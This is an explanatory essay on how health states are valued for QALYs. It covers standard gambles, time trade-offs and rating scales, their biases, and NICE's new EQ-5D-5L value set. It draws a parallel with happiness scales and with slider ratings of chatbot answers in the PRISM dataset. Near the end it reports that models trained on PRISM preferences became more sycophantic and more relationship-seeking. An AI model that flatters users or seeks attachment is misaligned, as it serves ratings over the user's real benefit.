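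The median respondent valued 10 years at 0.75 and 20 years at 0.90 in gambles between 40 years and immediate death. Someone with these values who is choosing between 20 years for certain and a gamble between 40 years and 10 should be indifferent when the chance r of 40 years is 0.60, since 0.90 = r + (1 − r) × 0.75. If she is loss-averse with λ = 2.25, however, she will require r to be 0.72, and the chained value of 20 years will be 0.93 instead of 0.90.

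Oliver found discrepancies in this direction. Chained values were significantly higher than direct ones in three of the four comparisons where the chained gamble's worst outcome was better than death. The two did not differ significantly in the three comparisons that changed only the best outcome. The sample was small and young, but earlier studies of described illnesses had found the same pattern.

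### People who refuse any risk of death

Some respondents will not accept any risk to their lives. In Oliver's study, at least one person would not give up 10 years of life for a treatment that offered 40 unless it was certain to work. That answer gives 10 years a value of 1.00, the same as 40 years, although Oliver had assumed that everyone would prefer to live longer.

Taken literally, refusing any risk of death violates continuity, because no probability below 1 is high enough. Few people follow such a rule, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to a shop. The respondent might have accepted a risk of one in a million but not one in a hundred, or she might have been objecting to the question. In each case, p = 1 shows only that she refused the gambles offered, not that the shorter life was as good as the longer one.

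One of van Osch's respondents, a 41-year-old woman, refused the gamble because "I still have to care for my children". Her reason is a good one, but it means her answer partly measures how much her children need her. In a related exercise with gambles over years of life, another person objected that God decides what will happen, and van Osch left that person out of the analysis. Excluding such people avoids meaningless values, but the average then describes only people willing to gamble.

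Reluctance to risk death is a particular problem when valuing milder illnesses, because it pushes their values close to 1, where they are hard to tell apart. In *Conventional and Chained Standard Gambles in the Assessment of Coronary Heart Disease*, Lalonde, Clarke and colleagues compared 39 healthy people with 35 people on diets for abnormal blood fats and 30 with angina, chest pain caused by heart disease. Both groups of patients gave lower average values than the healthy group on a rating scale and in a time trade-off, but neither direct nor chained gambles showed a difference. With groups this small, the gambles could have missed a modest difference, though the other two methods found one in the same people.

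### Expected utility as a norm

Defenders of the gamble can accept all this evidence and still keep expected utility as the standard for good decisions. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose using the theory to choose treatments without assuming that respondents follow it. Ideally, an interviewer would discuss inconsistent answers with the respondent and help her resolve them. If that is impossible, the researcher would correct the answers with formulas from prospect theory. In one experiment, these corrections removed the discrepancy between the standard gamble and a version in which the respondent adjusts the certain outcome instead of the probability. Later tests of such corrections have had mixed results.

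The proposal treats loss aversion and probability weighting as errors. That is plausible when one person values the same state at both 0.72 and 0.49, because at most one of those numbers can be right. It is less plausible if she understands the odds, has thought about both questions and still wants an 85% chance of success before she risks her life. A correction would then replace her considered judgement with a number she might reject.

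The corrections also depend on average values of γ and λ, many of which come from gambles over money. In the Murcia study, Bleichrodt and his colleagues estimated median values of λ for health between 1.53 and 2.13, with wide variation among students. A correction based on the average could therefore be much too large for one respondent and too small for another. No version of the formula changes an answer of 1.00 (see the last row of the table), so a person who refuses every risk of death still appears to consider her illness as good as full health.

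## The time trade-off

In a time trade-off, the respondent with arthritis imagines that she has ten years left to live, all with arthritis. She compares this with a shorter life in full health, and the researcher changes the length of the shorter life until she finds the two equally good. If seven healthy years are as good to her as ten with arthritis, her arthritis gets a value of 7/10, or 0.70. Unlike a standard gamble, the question involves no uncertainty, so probability weighting cannot distort her answer.

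Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan (2003), in *A Consistency Test of the Time Trade-Off*, used a typical version of the method with students in Barcelona. The students imagined having 13 more years to live with back pain, and decided whether to stay in that situation or change to a given number of years in full health. The first offers were 13 healthy years, which almost anyone would take, and 0, which almost anyone would refuse. The next were 11, 2, 9, 4, 7 and 5, approaching the point of indifference from both sides.

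### From years to a value

Bleichrodt derives the value from the same assumption as in the standard gamble, that living T years in state Q has a utility of H(Q) × G(T). If T₁ years in the state are as good as T₂ years in full health, then

H(Q) × G(T₁) = 1 × G(T₂)

and so

H(Q) = G(T₂) / G(T₁)

In the standard gamble, G cancelled out because every outcome except death lasted equally long. Here the two lives differ in length, so G remains. The usual solution is to assume that utility is linear in duration, meaning that the tenth year of life is worth as much as the first. Then G(T) = T, and the formula becomes

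H(Q) = T₂ / T₁

If the respondent cares less about distant years than about near ones, this formula gives too low a value. Suppose her utility for duration is T^0.8. Seven years are then worth 4.74 and ten years 6.31, so the true value of living with her arthritis is 4.74 / 6.31, or about 0.75, but the researcher recorded 0.70. The recorded value is too low because the formula counts the three years she gave up, the last of her life, as much as the earlier ones, though they mattered less to her.

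Bleichrodt cites several studies in which people's utility for duration curved in this way, so the bias is normally downward, though it may be fairly small. Van der Pol and Roux's *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off* (2005) found that correcting for people's preference for earlier years changed the values by about 0.03 on average. If someone discounts the future by 3% a year and the formula gives 0.70, their true value would be 0.73.

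A common check is whether people give up the same proportion of their remaining years, however many they have, for example 3 years out of 10 and 6 out of 20. Someone whose utility is T^0.8 rather than proportional to T would also pass, because G(T₂) / G(T₁) is then (T₂ / T₁)^0.8, which depends only on the proportion. Van der Pol and Roux found that people's answers passed both before and after a correction for each person's own time preference, so the researchers could not tell whether the corrected or uncorrected values were better.

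For a person with this kind of curve, multiplying years by the recorded value still ranks lives correctly, since ten years with arthritis count as seven healthy years and she regards the two as equally good. But it misstates how much better one life is than another. Her first three healthy years are worth about one and a half times as much to her as the eighth, ninth and tenth, yet each group of three adds three QALYs. The time trade-off measures value in healthy years, so its magnitudes are accurate only to the extent that each of those years is worth the same to the person.

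### States worse than being dead

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. They cannot express this by giving up healthy years, because they would prefer even zero healthy years to living in that state.

In the British survey of 1993, these respondents answered a different question, which Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016) describe in *Influenced from the start*. They compared immediate death with a ten-year life that began in the bad state and ended with t years in full health. At the point of indifference, the good years exactly make up for the bad ones:

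(10 − t) × H + t × 1 = 0

which gives H = −t / (10 − t). Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gives the state a value of −1. Someone who needs nine healthy years to make up for one bad year gives it −9, and a few such answers could dominate an average. The researchers therefore replaced every negative value with −t/10, which turns −1 into −0.5 and −9 into −0.9. This preserves the order of the negative values but not the ratios of the differences between them, so the new numbers do not form an interval scale with the original ones.

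Newer surveys avoid the replacement by adding healthy years at the beginning of both lives. In this lead-time version, one life consists of ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. The other consists of x years in full health and nothing else. If utility is linear in duration, indifference means that x = 10 + 10H, so

H = (x − 10) / 10

A respondent who finds six healthy years as good as the longer life is giving up four of her ten added years to avoid the bad state, so the state's value is −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, when she gives up all ten and would rather die immediately. This limit comes from the design of the question, since with twenty added years the lowest possible value would be −2. A respondent who scores the state at −1 may therefore value it at −1 or anything lower.

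In the composite time trade-off, now the usual method in large surveys, respondents answer the ordinary question for states they consider better than being dead and the lead-time question for states they consider worse.

The added years in the lead-time question also change the effect of curved utility, because they put the bad years at the end, where years count for less. If the utility of a life is the sum of the utilities of its years, and total utility over T years grows as T^0.8, then x = 6 implies a value of −0.45. The formula gives −0.40, which is too high. For a milder state, the ordinary question would give a value that is too low.

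### Losing years and counting in years

Bleichrodt describes two biases that push answers to the ordinary question upward, one of which is loss aversion. If the respondent takes ten years with arthritis as her reference point, better health is a gain and a shorter life is a loss. Because she weighs the loss more heavily, she will give up fewer years than she otherwise would, so T₂ and the recorded value are both too high.

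Scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to whatever the answer is expressed in, may also make respondents reluctant to give up years. In a time trade-off they answer in years, so they may pay more attention to the length of a life than to its quality.

A researcher can separate the two biases by reversing the question, asking how many years with arthritis equal seven healthy ones instead of how many healthy years equal ten with arthritis. The respondent now starts from full health and has to give it up for a longer life. If she is loss-averse, she will demand more extra years, which lowers T₂ / T₁. She still answers in years, so scale compatibility still biases the value upward.

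| Cause | Error in the ordinary question | Error in the reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Later years matter less | Too low | Too low |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too low |
| Scale compatibility | Too high | Too high |

Bleichrodt and colleagues used this reversal to test for loss aversion. In Barcelona, 51 economics students first answered the ordinary question about back pain for 13, 19, 24, 31 and 38 years. Two weeks later, each student got the reversed question, with her earlier answers as the numbers of healthy years. If a student had first said that 13 years of back pain were as good as 8 healthy years, she should have answered 13 when asked how many years of back pain were as good as 8 healthy years. If she said 16 instead, the value of back pain would fall from 0.62 to 0.50.

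This test does not require linear utility, because a consistent person who always prefers a longer life will return to the number she started with whatever the shape of G. After excluding nine students, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the reversed questions gave significantly lower values at 13, 19 and 24 years, as loss aversion predicts, but found no significant difference at 31 or 38 years.

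They repeated the test with 65 economics students in Murcia, who valued two other states over 13, 24 and 38 years. The reversed questions again gave lower values at 13 and 24 years, but there was no significant difference at 38. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to exchange years for health when they have more years to spare, which would weaken loss aversion.

Most surveys use ten years, which is shorter than any period in these experiments, so Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that the resulting values are probably too high. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The students always answered the ordinary question first, so practice might explain part of the difference, although it is not obvious why practice would lower the values. Bleichrodt and colleagues also discuss two other studies, one with mixed results and one that found no systematic sign of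 loss aversion. Each person in the second study made only one choice, so the bias may depend on the search for a point of indifference.

If loss aversion were the only bias and were strongest over short periods, the ordinary question should have given clearly higher values at 13 years than at 38, but in their results it did not. Something else must have offset the effect, and knowing the direction of each bias is not enough to work out the size of the remaining error.

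### When people will not trade, or do not want more years

Someone who refuses to give up any time is treating ten years with her illness as equal to ten healthy years, so the formula gives her illness a value of 1.00, the same as full health. As with a refusal of every gamble, this value may not match what she thinks. For example, she might have been willing to give up a few weeks when the smallest step on offer was six months.

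In Barcelona, two of the 51 students were unwilling to make some of the trades, and Bleichrodt and colleagues left them out. Someone who refuses to give up any time when the question offers three years of life might still trade when it offers thirty, because willingness to trade can depend on the length of life in the question. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a 1981 study of choices about throat cancer by McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, who found that people would not give up any time when they had only a short time left, but would once the time left passed a certain length.

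Very bad states cause the opposite problem. People may want to live in such a state for a few years but not for many, so adding years can eventually make the life worse. The worse of the two states in the Murcia study left people unable to work, study or do housework, and also involved pain, anxiety and some trouble walking and washing. The choices of 19 of the 65 students implied that they did not always prefer to live longer in this state, compared with only two students for the milder one. No single number, multiplied by years, can describe the preferences of someone who wants five years in a state but would find twenty unbearable. A survey that asks only about ten years would not reveal this pattern.

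Even among students who always wanted more years, the proportion they would give up sometimes depended on the length of life in the question. Bleichrodt and colleagues found mixed evidence of this in the ordinary questions, but significant changes for all three health states in the reversed ones. They also warn that a constant proportion can result from a shortcut, such as always giving up half because halves are easy to work out. They chose periods like 13 and 19 years partly to make such shortcuts harder.

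### The first offer

The researcher has to choose a first offer before searching for the respondent's point of indifference, and the theory doesn't determine what that offer should be. A respondent with settled preferences would reach the same answer from any starting point, but one who is unsure may stay close to the first number she sees.

Augestad and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 1,249 Norwegians. The respondents valued eight states from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 484 people who did lead-time questions to eleven groups. The groups' first offers ranged from 10 to 20 years in full health, equivalent to values from 0 to 1. Every group then followed the same procedure, in which the offer moved up or down one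 step at a time.

Raising the first offer by one year raised the final answer by 0.19 years, or about 0.02 in value. The average value therefore differed by 0.19 between the lowest and highest starting points. This estimate excludes people whose answers suggested that they had misunderstood, such as those who rated the worst state above the best; including everyone raised the difference to 0.37. Some respondents might have called the first two lives equally good just to finish sooner, but removing all such answers reduced the estimates only slightly.

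The other respondents answered questions like those in the 1993 British survey. One group began, as in that survey, with a choice between the illness and immediate death, while the other began with an offer of five healthy years. The second group's values were 0.09 higher after exclusions and 0.40 higher with everyone included. The first group also had more trouble with the task, and a third of them met the criteria for exclusion, compared with 9% of the second group. Augestad and colleagues point out that the early mention of death may itself have affected the answers, and that an interviewer might reduce the influence of the first offer by keeping people more engaged.

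The starting point hardly changed the order of the eight states or the relative distances between them. Adding the same amount to every state would be harmless if only the differences between states mattered, but QALYs also depend on each state's distance from dead and from full health, which stay fixed at 0 and 1. An upward shift therefore favours treatments that prolong life over those that restore full health. If a biased starting point raises the values of two states from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.7, moving a patient from the first state to the second is still worth 0.2 QALYs a year. But keeping a patient alive in the second state is now worth 0.7 instead of 0.6, and curing her completely is worth 0.3 instead of 0.4.

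### What depends on the values

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments to recommend to the National Health Service in England, partly by comparing their extra cost with the extra QALYs they provide. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, and a value set turns each description into a number. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity in each of five areas, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health. The older EQ-5D-3L has three levels and 243 states.

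Rowen and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults in 2023, nearly all by video, for *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Each person valued 10 states in composite time trade-offs. Participants could then mark answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for all 3,125 from the remaining answers. The worst state has a value of −0.567 in the new value set, so a year in it subtracts more than half a QALY. The worst state in the old value set had a value of −0.594.

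The two sets have similar lowest values but differ considerably above them. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found that the new values are generally higher and closer together. The average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322, though the two questionnaires do not describe the same set of states. Some similar states also changed order, so moving from one to the other counts as an improvement in one set and a deterioration in the other.

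Higher and more compressed health-state values raise the cost per QALY of treatments that improve quality of life and lower it for treatments that extend life. Suppose a skin treatment costs £26,000 and raises a patient's health-state value from 0.60 to 0.80 for ten years. It provides 2 QALYs at £13,000 each. If the new values are 0.72 and 0.85, it provides only 1.3 QALYs at £20,000 each. Suppose also that a cancer drug costs £36,000 and gives a patient two more years of life at a value of 0.60. It provides 1.2 QALYs at £30,000 each. If the new value is 0.72, it provides 1.44 QALYs at £25,000 each.

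Biz and colleagues found the same pattern when they recalculated 39 NICE decisions published between 2016 and 2024. For the 17 decisions on cancer medicines, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12%. For the 11 on medicines that treat other conditions without extending life, it rose by a median of 59%, because the median gain in QALYs shrank by 37%. These medicines included treatments for migraine, psoriasis, eczema and ulcerative colitis, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). For the other 11 decisions, on medicines that extend the lives of people with conditions other than cancer, the cost per QALY fell in seven cases and rose in four. Biz and colleagues did not select the decisions at random, so the exact percentages may not hold for all NICE decisions.

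These changes show that the choice of value set can matter as much as a large change in a medicine's price, but they do not measure the bias in either set. NICE explains in *The EQ-5D-5L*, a set of answers for the public, that people now appear less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. But the researchers interviewed different people some thirty years later, used a different questionnaire and form of time trade-off, and fitted a different statistical model. A real change in preferences or any of these changes in method could have produced part of the difference between the value sets.

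NICE confirmed in an interim methods statement on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set for medicine appraisals and guidelines. Lamb (2026) reports this in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. In April, NICE had proposed to apply the new values only to evaluations that began after the change, and not to reopen old recommendations solely because of them.

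The new values favour life-extending treatments because of how people answered questions about their own lives. In *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, points out that people often answer differently when asked how a health service should spend its money. For patients near the end of life, many would put improving the remaining time ahead of extending it. A person can, without contradiction, want more years for herself and think the health service should put other patients' comfort first.

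## Visual analogue scales and numerical ratings

On a visual analogue scale, the respondent with arthritis marks on a line how good or bad a state of health is, and the researcher reads off a number. She doesn't have to give up anything, whereas she had to risk her life in the standard gamble and give up years of life in the time trade-off.

Parkin and Devlin (2004), in *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations*, describe the scale used in the EQ-5D questionnaire. It is a vertical 20 cm line that looks like a thermometer and runs from 0, the worst imaginable state of health, to 100, the best. Respondents read descriptions of several states and place each one on the line, and later they place being dead on it too. If someone places a state midway between two others, researchers take this to mean that she considers the two differences equal.

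QALYs need a scale on which dead is 0 and full health is 1. If R(Q) is the respondent's mark for state Q, its value is

(R(Q) − R(dead)) / (R(full health) − R(dead))

Suppose a respondent puts full health at 95, arthritis at 68 and dead at 5. Arthritis then gets a value of (68 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 0.70. A state she places below dead gets a negative value, but it can't be lower than −5/90, or −0.06, because the line stops at 0. If she had put dead at 40, the lowest possible value would be −0.73. In some surveys the line runs from death to full health, so the researcher only has to divide each mark by 100.

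Both calculations change only the zero and the unit, so they cannot correct a respondent who spaced her marks badly.

### Why economists call it choiceless

Parkin and Devlin quote a common objection, that a rating "involves no choice, so it is not possible to observe any trade-off". For a similar reason, van Osch denies that ratings are utilities, though she notes that researchers often use them because they are practical. A respondent who marks arthritis at 70 has not said what she would give up to avoid it, as she does when she says that seven healthy years are as good as ten with arthritis. A researcher can compare that exchange with others she would accept.

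Parkin and Devlin reply that people don't give anything up in the other surveys either, since they only say what they would do. They also argue that rating several states involves trade-offs. Someone who places a state with moderate pain below one with some trouble doing daily activities has judged that the pain is worse. That is true, but her judgement gives only the order of the two states, which a simple choice between them would also show. It doesn't check the size of the gap between her marks.

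Defenders of ratings need the marks to form what Dyer and Sarin call a measurable value function, in which larger gaps between marks always correspond to stronger preferences. This claim can be tested. Once dead is set at 0 and full health at 1, only one such function fits a person's preferences, so a state should get the same value whichever other states she rates alongside it.

### How the other states change a rating

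People tend to spread their marks over the whole line. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008), in *Health Utility Bias*, illustrate the effect with a state whose true value is 0.40. One group rates it among states worth between 0.30 and 0.70, and another group among states worth between 0 and 1. If people stretched the range they saw to fill the line completely, the first group would put the state at

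(0.40 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25

and the second would put it at 0.40. The first group would also move a state worth 0.60 up to 0.75. The difference between the two states would then be 0.50 instead of 0.20.

The number of states on each side matters as well. People spread out their marks where the states are crowded together, so a state ends up higher if most of the others are worse and lower if most are better. The psychologist Allen Parducci combined these range and frequency effects in a formula:

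rating = w × (position within the range) + (1 − w) × (share of the other states that are worse)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If w = 0.5 and a state is 40% of the way up the range, people rate it at 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 when 80% of the other states are worse, and at 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 when only 20% are worse.

Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, found such an effect among 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. Two groups each rated six states involving back pain or rheumatism on a line from immediate death to full health. Four of the states were the same for both groups. One of these involved some difficulty with daily tasks, limits on leisure and frequent light to moderate pain. Its average rating was 0.62 in the group that saw two worse states and 0.71 in the group that saw three. The other shared states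 had the same rank in both groups, and their ratings hardly differed. In standard gambles, the second group gave the state a slightly lower value than the first, though the difference was not significant, so the higher rating is unlikely to mean that the second group minded the state less.

The experiment tested only the frequency effect, because the best and worst of the six states were the same for everyone. Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee also varied the context in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion* (2001). Doctor and colleagues report that context affected the ratings much more than the gambles.

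Parducci's theory is a formula, so a researcher can invert it to correct a rating. With w = 0.5, a rating of 0.60 for a state that is better than 80% of the others becomes (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.40. In 1998 Schwartz used the theory to correct Bleichrodt and Johannesson's data, and the inconsistency disappeared. Robinson and colleagues got the same result with their own data. Parkin and Devlin conclude that corrected ratings may measure strength of preference after all.

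The correction's success means that context distorts ratings in a regular way. It is weaker evidence about what the corrected numbers measure, because two groups can agree on values whose spacing is wrong. The correction also recovers only a state's position within the range that people saw. In the example with the narrow range, it would give 0.25, and converting this to 0.40 would require already knowing that the range ran from 0.30 to 0.70. Including dead and full health among the rated states helps because they then set the range, provided no state is worse than dead.

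Doctor and colleagues point out that context raises some ratings and lowers others, so averaging over many studies should reduce the errors. They therefore treat pooled ratings as a benchmark for the other health methods. A single survey has only one set of health states, so its ratings keep whatever error that set produces.

### Rating one thing at a time

Bleichrodt and Johannesson suggest that the scale may be useful only if people rate each state on its own. But someone who sees a single state has to supply her own comparison. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people how large the number 9 was and another group how large 221 was, on a scale from 1 for "very very small" to 10 for "very very large". The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 makes people think of other one-digit numbers, while 221 makes them think of three-digit ones.

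This result depends on the response scale. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, reproduced it with the original question, where the average ratings were 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. More than half of the people who saw 9 rated it 9, apparently because they confused the number they were judging with the numbers on the scale. When other participants used a slider without numbers, they rated 221 larger, at 3.79 against 2.61 for 9. But on the same kind of slider, people who saw −2 rated it larger than others rated 2. Leong and colleagues suggest that −2 brings negative numbers to mind, and that it looks fairly large next to those. This second result supports Birnbaum's warning about comparing ratings from people who saw different things, although his best-known example does not.

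Similarly, in *It must be awful for them*, a study of ratings for lung disease, patients and healthy people distinguished less sharply between a mild and a severe case when they saw each alone than when other cases showed them how severe the disease could be. Rating states separately avoids one kind of context effect but can make real differences look too small.

### Avoiding the ends of the line

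Some respondents avoid the ends of a scale, perhaps because they are reluctant to call anything the best or the worst. If a respondent compresses all her marks, including those for dead and full health, into the range from 5 to 95, the rescaling formula removes the effect. It cannot do so if dead and full health are fixed as the ends of the line. She might then mark a mild illness worth 0.98 at 0.93. The loss from a year with the illness would appear to be 0.07 QALYs instead of 0.02, three and a half times the true figure. In standard gambles, reluctance to risk death tends to make such losses appear too small.

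Parkin and Devlin report that Torrance, Feeny and Furlong (2001), in *Visual analog scales*, found this avoidance near the top of the scale and could correct for it. McCabe and Stevens (2004), in *Visual Analogue Scales*, object that nobody knew how the avoidance interacts with range and frequency effects, or whether correcting for each in turn would remove both.

### The case for ratings

Ratings are cheap, quick and can be completed without an interviewer. Even McCabe and Stevens, who want health economists to stop using ratings to measure preferences, cite a review in which more than 90% of respondents typically completed the task. Ratings also avoid several of the biases in the other methods, because they involve no probabilities to misjudge, no future years to discount and no loss to accept in exchange for a gain.

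Parkin and Devlin add that a health service may not want values that include people's attitudes to risk. In their example, a person with slight trouble walking rates her health at 0.90. A treatment offers a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of a state that she rates at 0.02, in which she could not wash or dress herself. The average rating after treatment is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902, which is slightly better than no treatment, but she may well refuse it as too risky. If 1,000 such people take it, about 900 will be cured and 100 will be much worse off. Because the health service can predict this distribution of outcomes, Parkin and Devlin think adding up the ratings may be the right way to judge it.

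The sum is reliable only if the marks are spaced accurately. The 900 people gain 0.10 each, or 90 in total, and the 100 lose 0.88 each, or 88 in total. If this person avoided the top of the line and her trouble walking is really worth 0.91 rather than 0.90, the gains fall to 81 and the losses rise to 89, which reverses the decision. Even with perfect measurements, someone could object to making 100 people severely ill to cure 900 of a slight problem.

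Torrance and his colleagues recommend a limited role for ratings, alongside standard gambles or perhaps time trade-offs. McCabe and Stevens reply that simple ranking familiarises respondents with the states as well as rating does. They also note that British surveys had obtained between 6 and 13 gambles or time trade-offs from each person, so the burden on respondents is manageable. They think the complexity of correcting ratings outweighs the ease of the questions.

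### Can new labels reverse a result?

Economists have had a similar argument about happiness surveys, which may ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Analysts often score these answers 3, 2 and 1 and compare averages. Suppose everyone in one town is pretty happy, while in another town 45% are very happy and 55% are not too happy. The averages are 2 and 1.9, so the first town seems happier. But if the top answer scores 4 instead of 3, which keeps the answers in the same order, the second town's average rises to 2.35 and it seems happier.

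Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) show in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* how general this problem is. A standard method assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and estimates the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the answers. Replacing each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where c is any positive number, keeps everyone in the same order. The group's average then becomes e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), which depends on the spread as well as the mean. Suppose one group has μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 0 and σ = 1.2. The first group is happier on the original scale, but with c = 1 the exponents are 0.60 and 0.72, so the second group is happier. Unless the two spreads are exactly equal, some transformation of this kind reverses the ranking. Bond and Lang reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research.

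The order of people's ratings doesn't show whether each step on the scale stands for the same difference in feeling, but the steps may be fairly even. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) compared people's ratings with what they did afterwards, using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries. The lower people rated their feelings about a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the steps were very uneven, the link between feelings and actions would have to be uneven in just the opposite way to produce this pattern. That would be a surprising coincidence, though not impossible, since whether someone leaves a job also depends on her savings and her other offers.

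Michael Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a reason to expect survey respondents to use equal steps. They want to be understood, and equal spacing is the most obvious way to interpret a row of numbers. But people who intend to use equal steps may not succeed. Bleichrodt and Johannesson told their students that the distances between marks should reflect the strength of their preferences, and the choice of other states still moved one average rating by 0.10. So a scale can be nearly linear on average across a large survey and still mislead about a particular comparison.

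### Rating chatbot answers

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. Each participant wrote a prompt, saw up to four answers, each from a different model, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest and rated two of its answers at each turn. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings.

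Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because ratings can express how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because a researcher can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that rating takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

Participants differed more on some questions than on others. Before the conversations, they used similar sliders to say how far they agreed that various qualities were important in a chatbot. For factuality, fluency and helpfulness, the averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. For alignment with the participant's own values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26. Some of this spread may come from different habits in using a slider. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007) found in *Individual differences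 in the use of the response scale* that such habits were a major source of variation in health ratings. But these habits would affect all the questions, so they probably don't explain the whole difference in spread. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which may explain part of it.

Context very likely affects ratings of answers too. A mediocre answer should score higher next to three bad ones than next to three excellent ones. This effect seems to have limits, though. In the later turns, both answers came from the same model and were more alike, and their scores differed less than those in the first turn, so participants evidently did not spread every set of answers across the whole slider. Hiding the scores prevents the confusion that led people to rate 9 as a 9. But some participants may hesitate to call any answer perfect, and the slider has no equivalent of "dead"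 and "full health" that a researcher could use to rescale their marks.

A more serious problem for estimating welfare is that "Terrible" and "Perfect" rate an answer relative to its own prompt. A participant could give a bad recipe 5 and a good one 95, and do the same for bad and good advice about chest pain. Both gaps are 90 points, although the advice matters far more. Sliders can therefore show how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but not how much weight each prompt should get, which is what Whitfill and Slocum's health service and writing company disagreed about.

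Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back for *PRISM-X*, to test models trained on the original data. The training used only pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it ignored how far apart participants had rated them on the slider. Participants talked to four models side by side, ranked them, rated them on the same slider and said how much they would pay for each. They preferred the models trained on PRISM to an ordinary one, but those models were also more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People can rate a conversation highly because it flattered them, even if it didn't benefit them.

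## How far the health methods agree, and whether their biases can be corrected

If the standard gamble, the time trade-off and the rating scale measured the same quantity, someone who valued her arthritis at 0.70 in one of them would give it about 0.70 in the others. Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997), in *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*, tested this with 104 students, most of them studying medicine, who valued 13 states of health by five methods. The bottom of every scale was the worst imaginable state of health instead of death, so that the methods would have the same end points. These are the average values for four of the states:

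| State of health | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with daily activities | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Some problems with self-care, daily activities and mood | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Severe pain, and some problems with walking, daily activities and mood | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Severe pain, severe problems with walking, self-care and daily activities, and some with mood | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

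The states are in the same order in every column, but the distances between them differ. In the gambles and time trade-offs, the drop from the third state to the fourth is more than twice the drop from the first to the second. In the ratings, it is smaller than the drop from the first to the second. Changing a column's zero and unit cannot remove this disagreement, so at least one column is not an interval scale of how strongly the students preferred one state to another.

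A formula can relate average ratings to average time trade-off values, but its exponent has differed between studies. Krabbe and colleagues found that the formula rating = 1 − (1 − time trade-off value)^0.42 accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings. George Torrance had found an exponent of 0.62 in 1976. A rating of 0.50 converts to a time trade-off value of 0.81 with the first exponent and 0.67 with the second, so researchers can't rely on a single exponent to convert ratings, which are less expensive to collect, into time trade-off values.

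The students also made pairwise choices, and in one version they graded the strength of each preference from 1 to 9. Neither version produced a stable scale, partly because the researchers had left out every pair in which one state was plainly better than the other.

### Why gambles give higher values

The gamble gave a slightly higher average than the time trade-off for all 13 states, and later studies found the same pattern. In *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, Lipman and Pachur asked 167 people in Britain about four chronic conditions. Arthritis, for example, averaged 0.66 in gambles and 0.61 in time trade-offs. In *A comparison of individual and collective decision making*, the average gap was 0.03 at the start and larger for more severe states. Neither practice nor deciding in groups reduced the gap, so inexperience probably does not explain it.

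Economists used to attribute the gap between standard gamble and time trade-off values to people caring less about distant years, which lowers time trade-off values but not gamble values. Bleichrodt objected in 2002 that, if this were the only cause, gamble values would always fit people's preferences at least as well as time trade-off values, because the gamble relies on one fewer assumption. Several studies had found that time trade-off values fit better. His own explanation also includes the other biases.

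| Cause | Error in the standard gamble | Error in the time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Later years matter less | None | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | None |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Either direction | Too high |

Scale compatibility is the extra weight people give to the attribute they answer in. In a standard gamble they answer in probabilities, and the question contains several, so the bias can go in either direction. Respondents who focus on the chance of a cure will accept worse odds, while those who focus on the chance of death, or on the certainty of staying as they are, will demand better ones.

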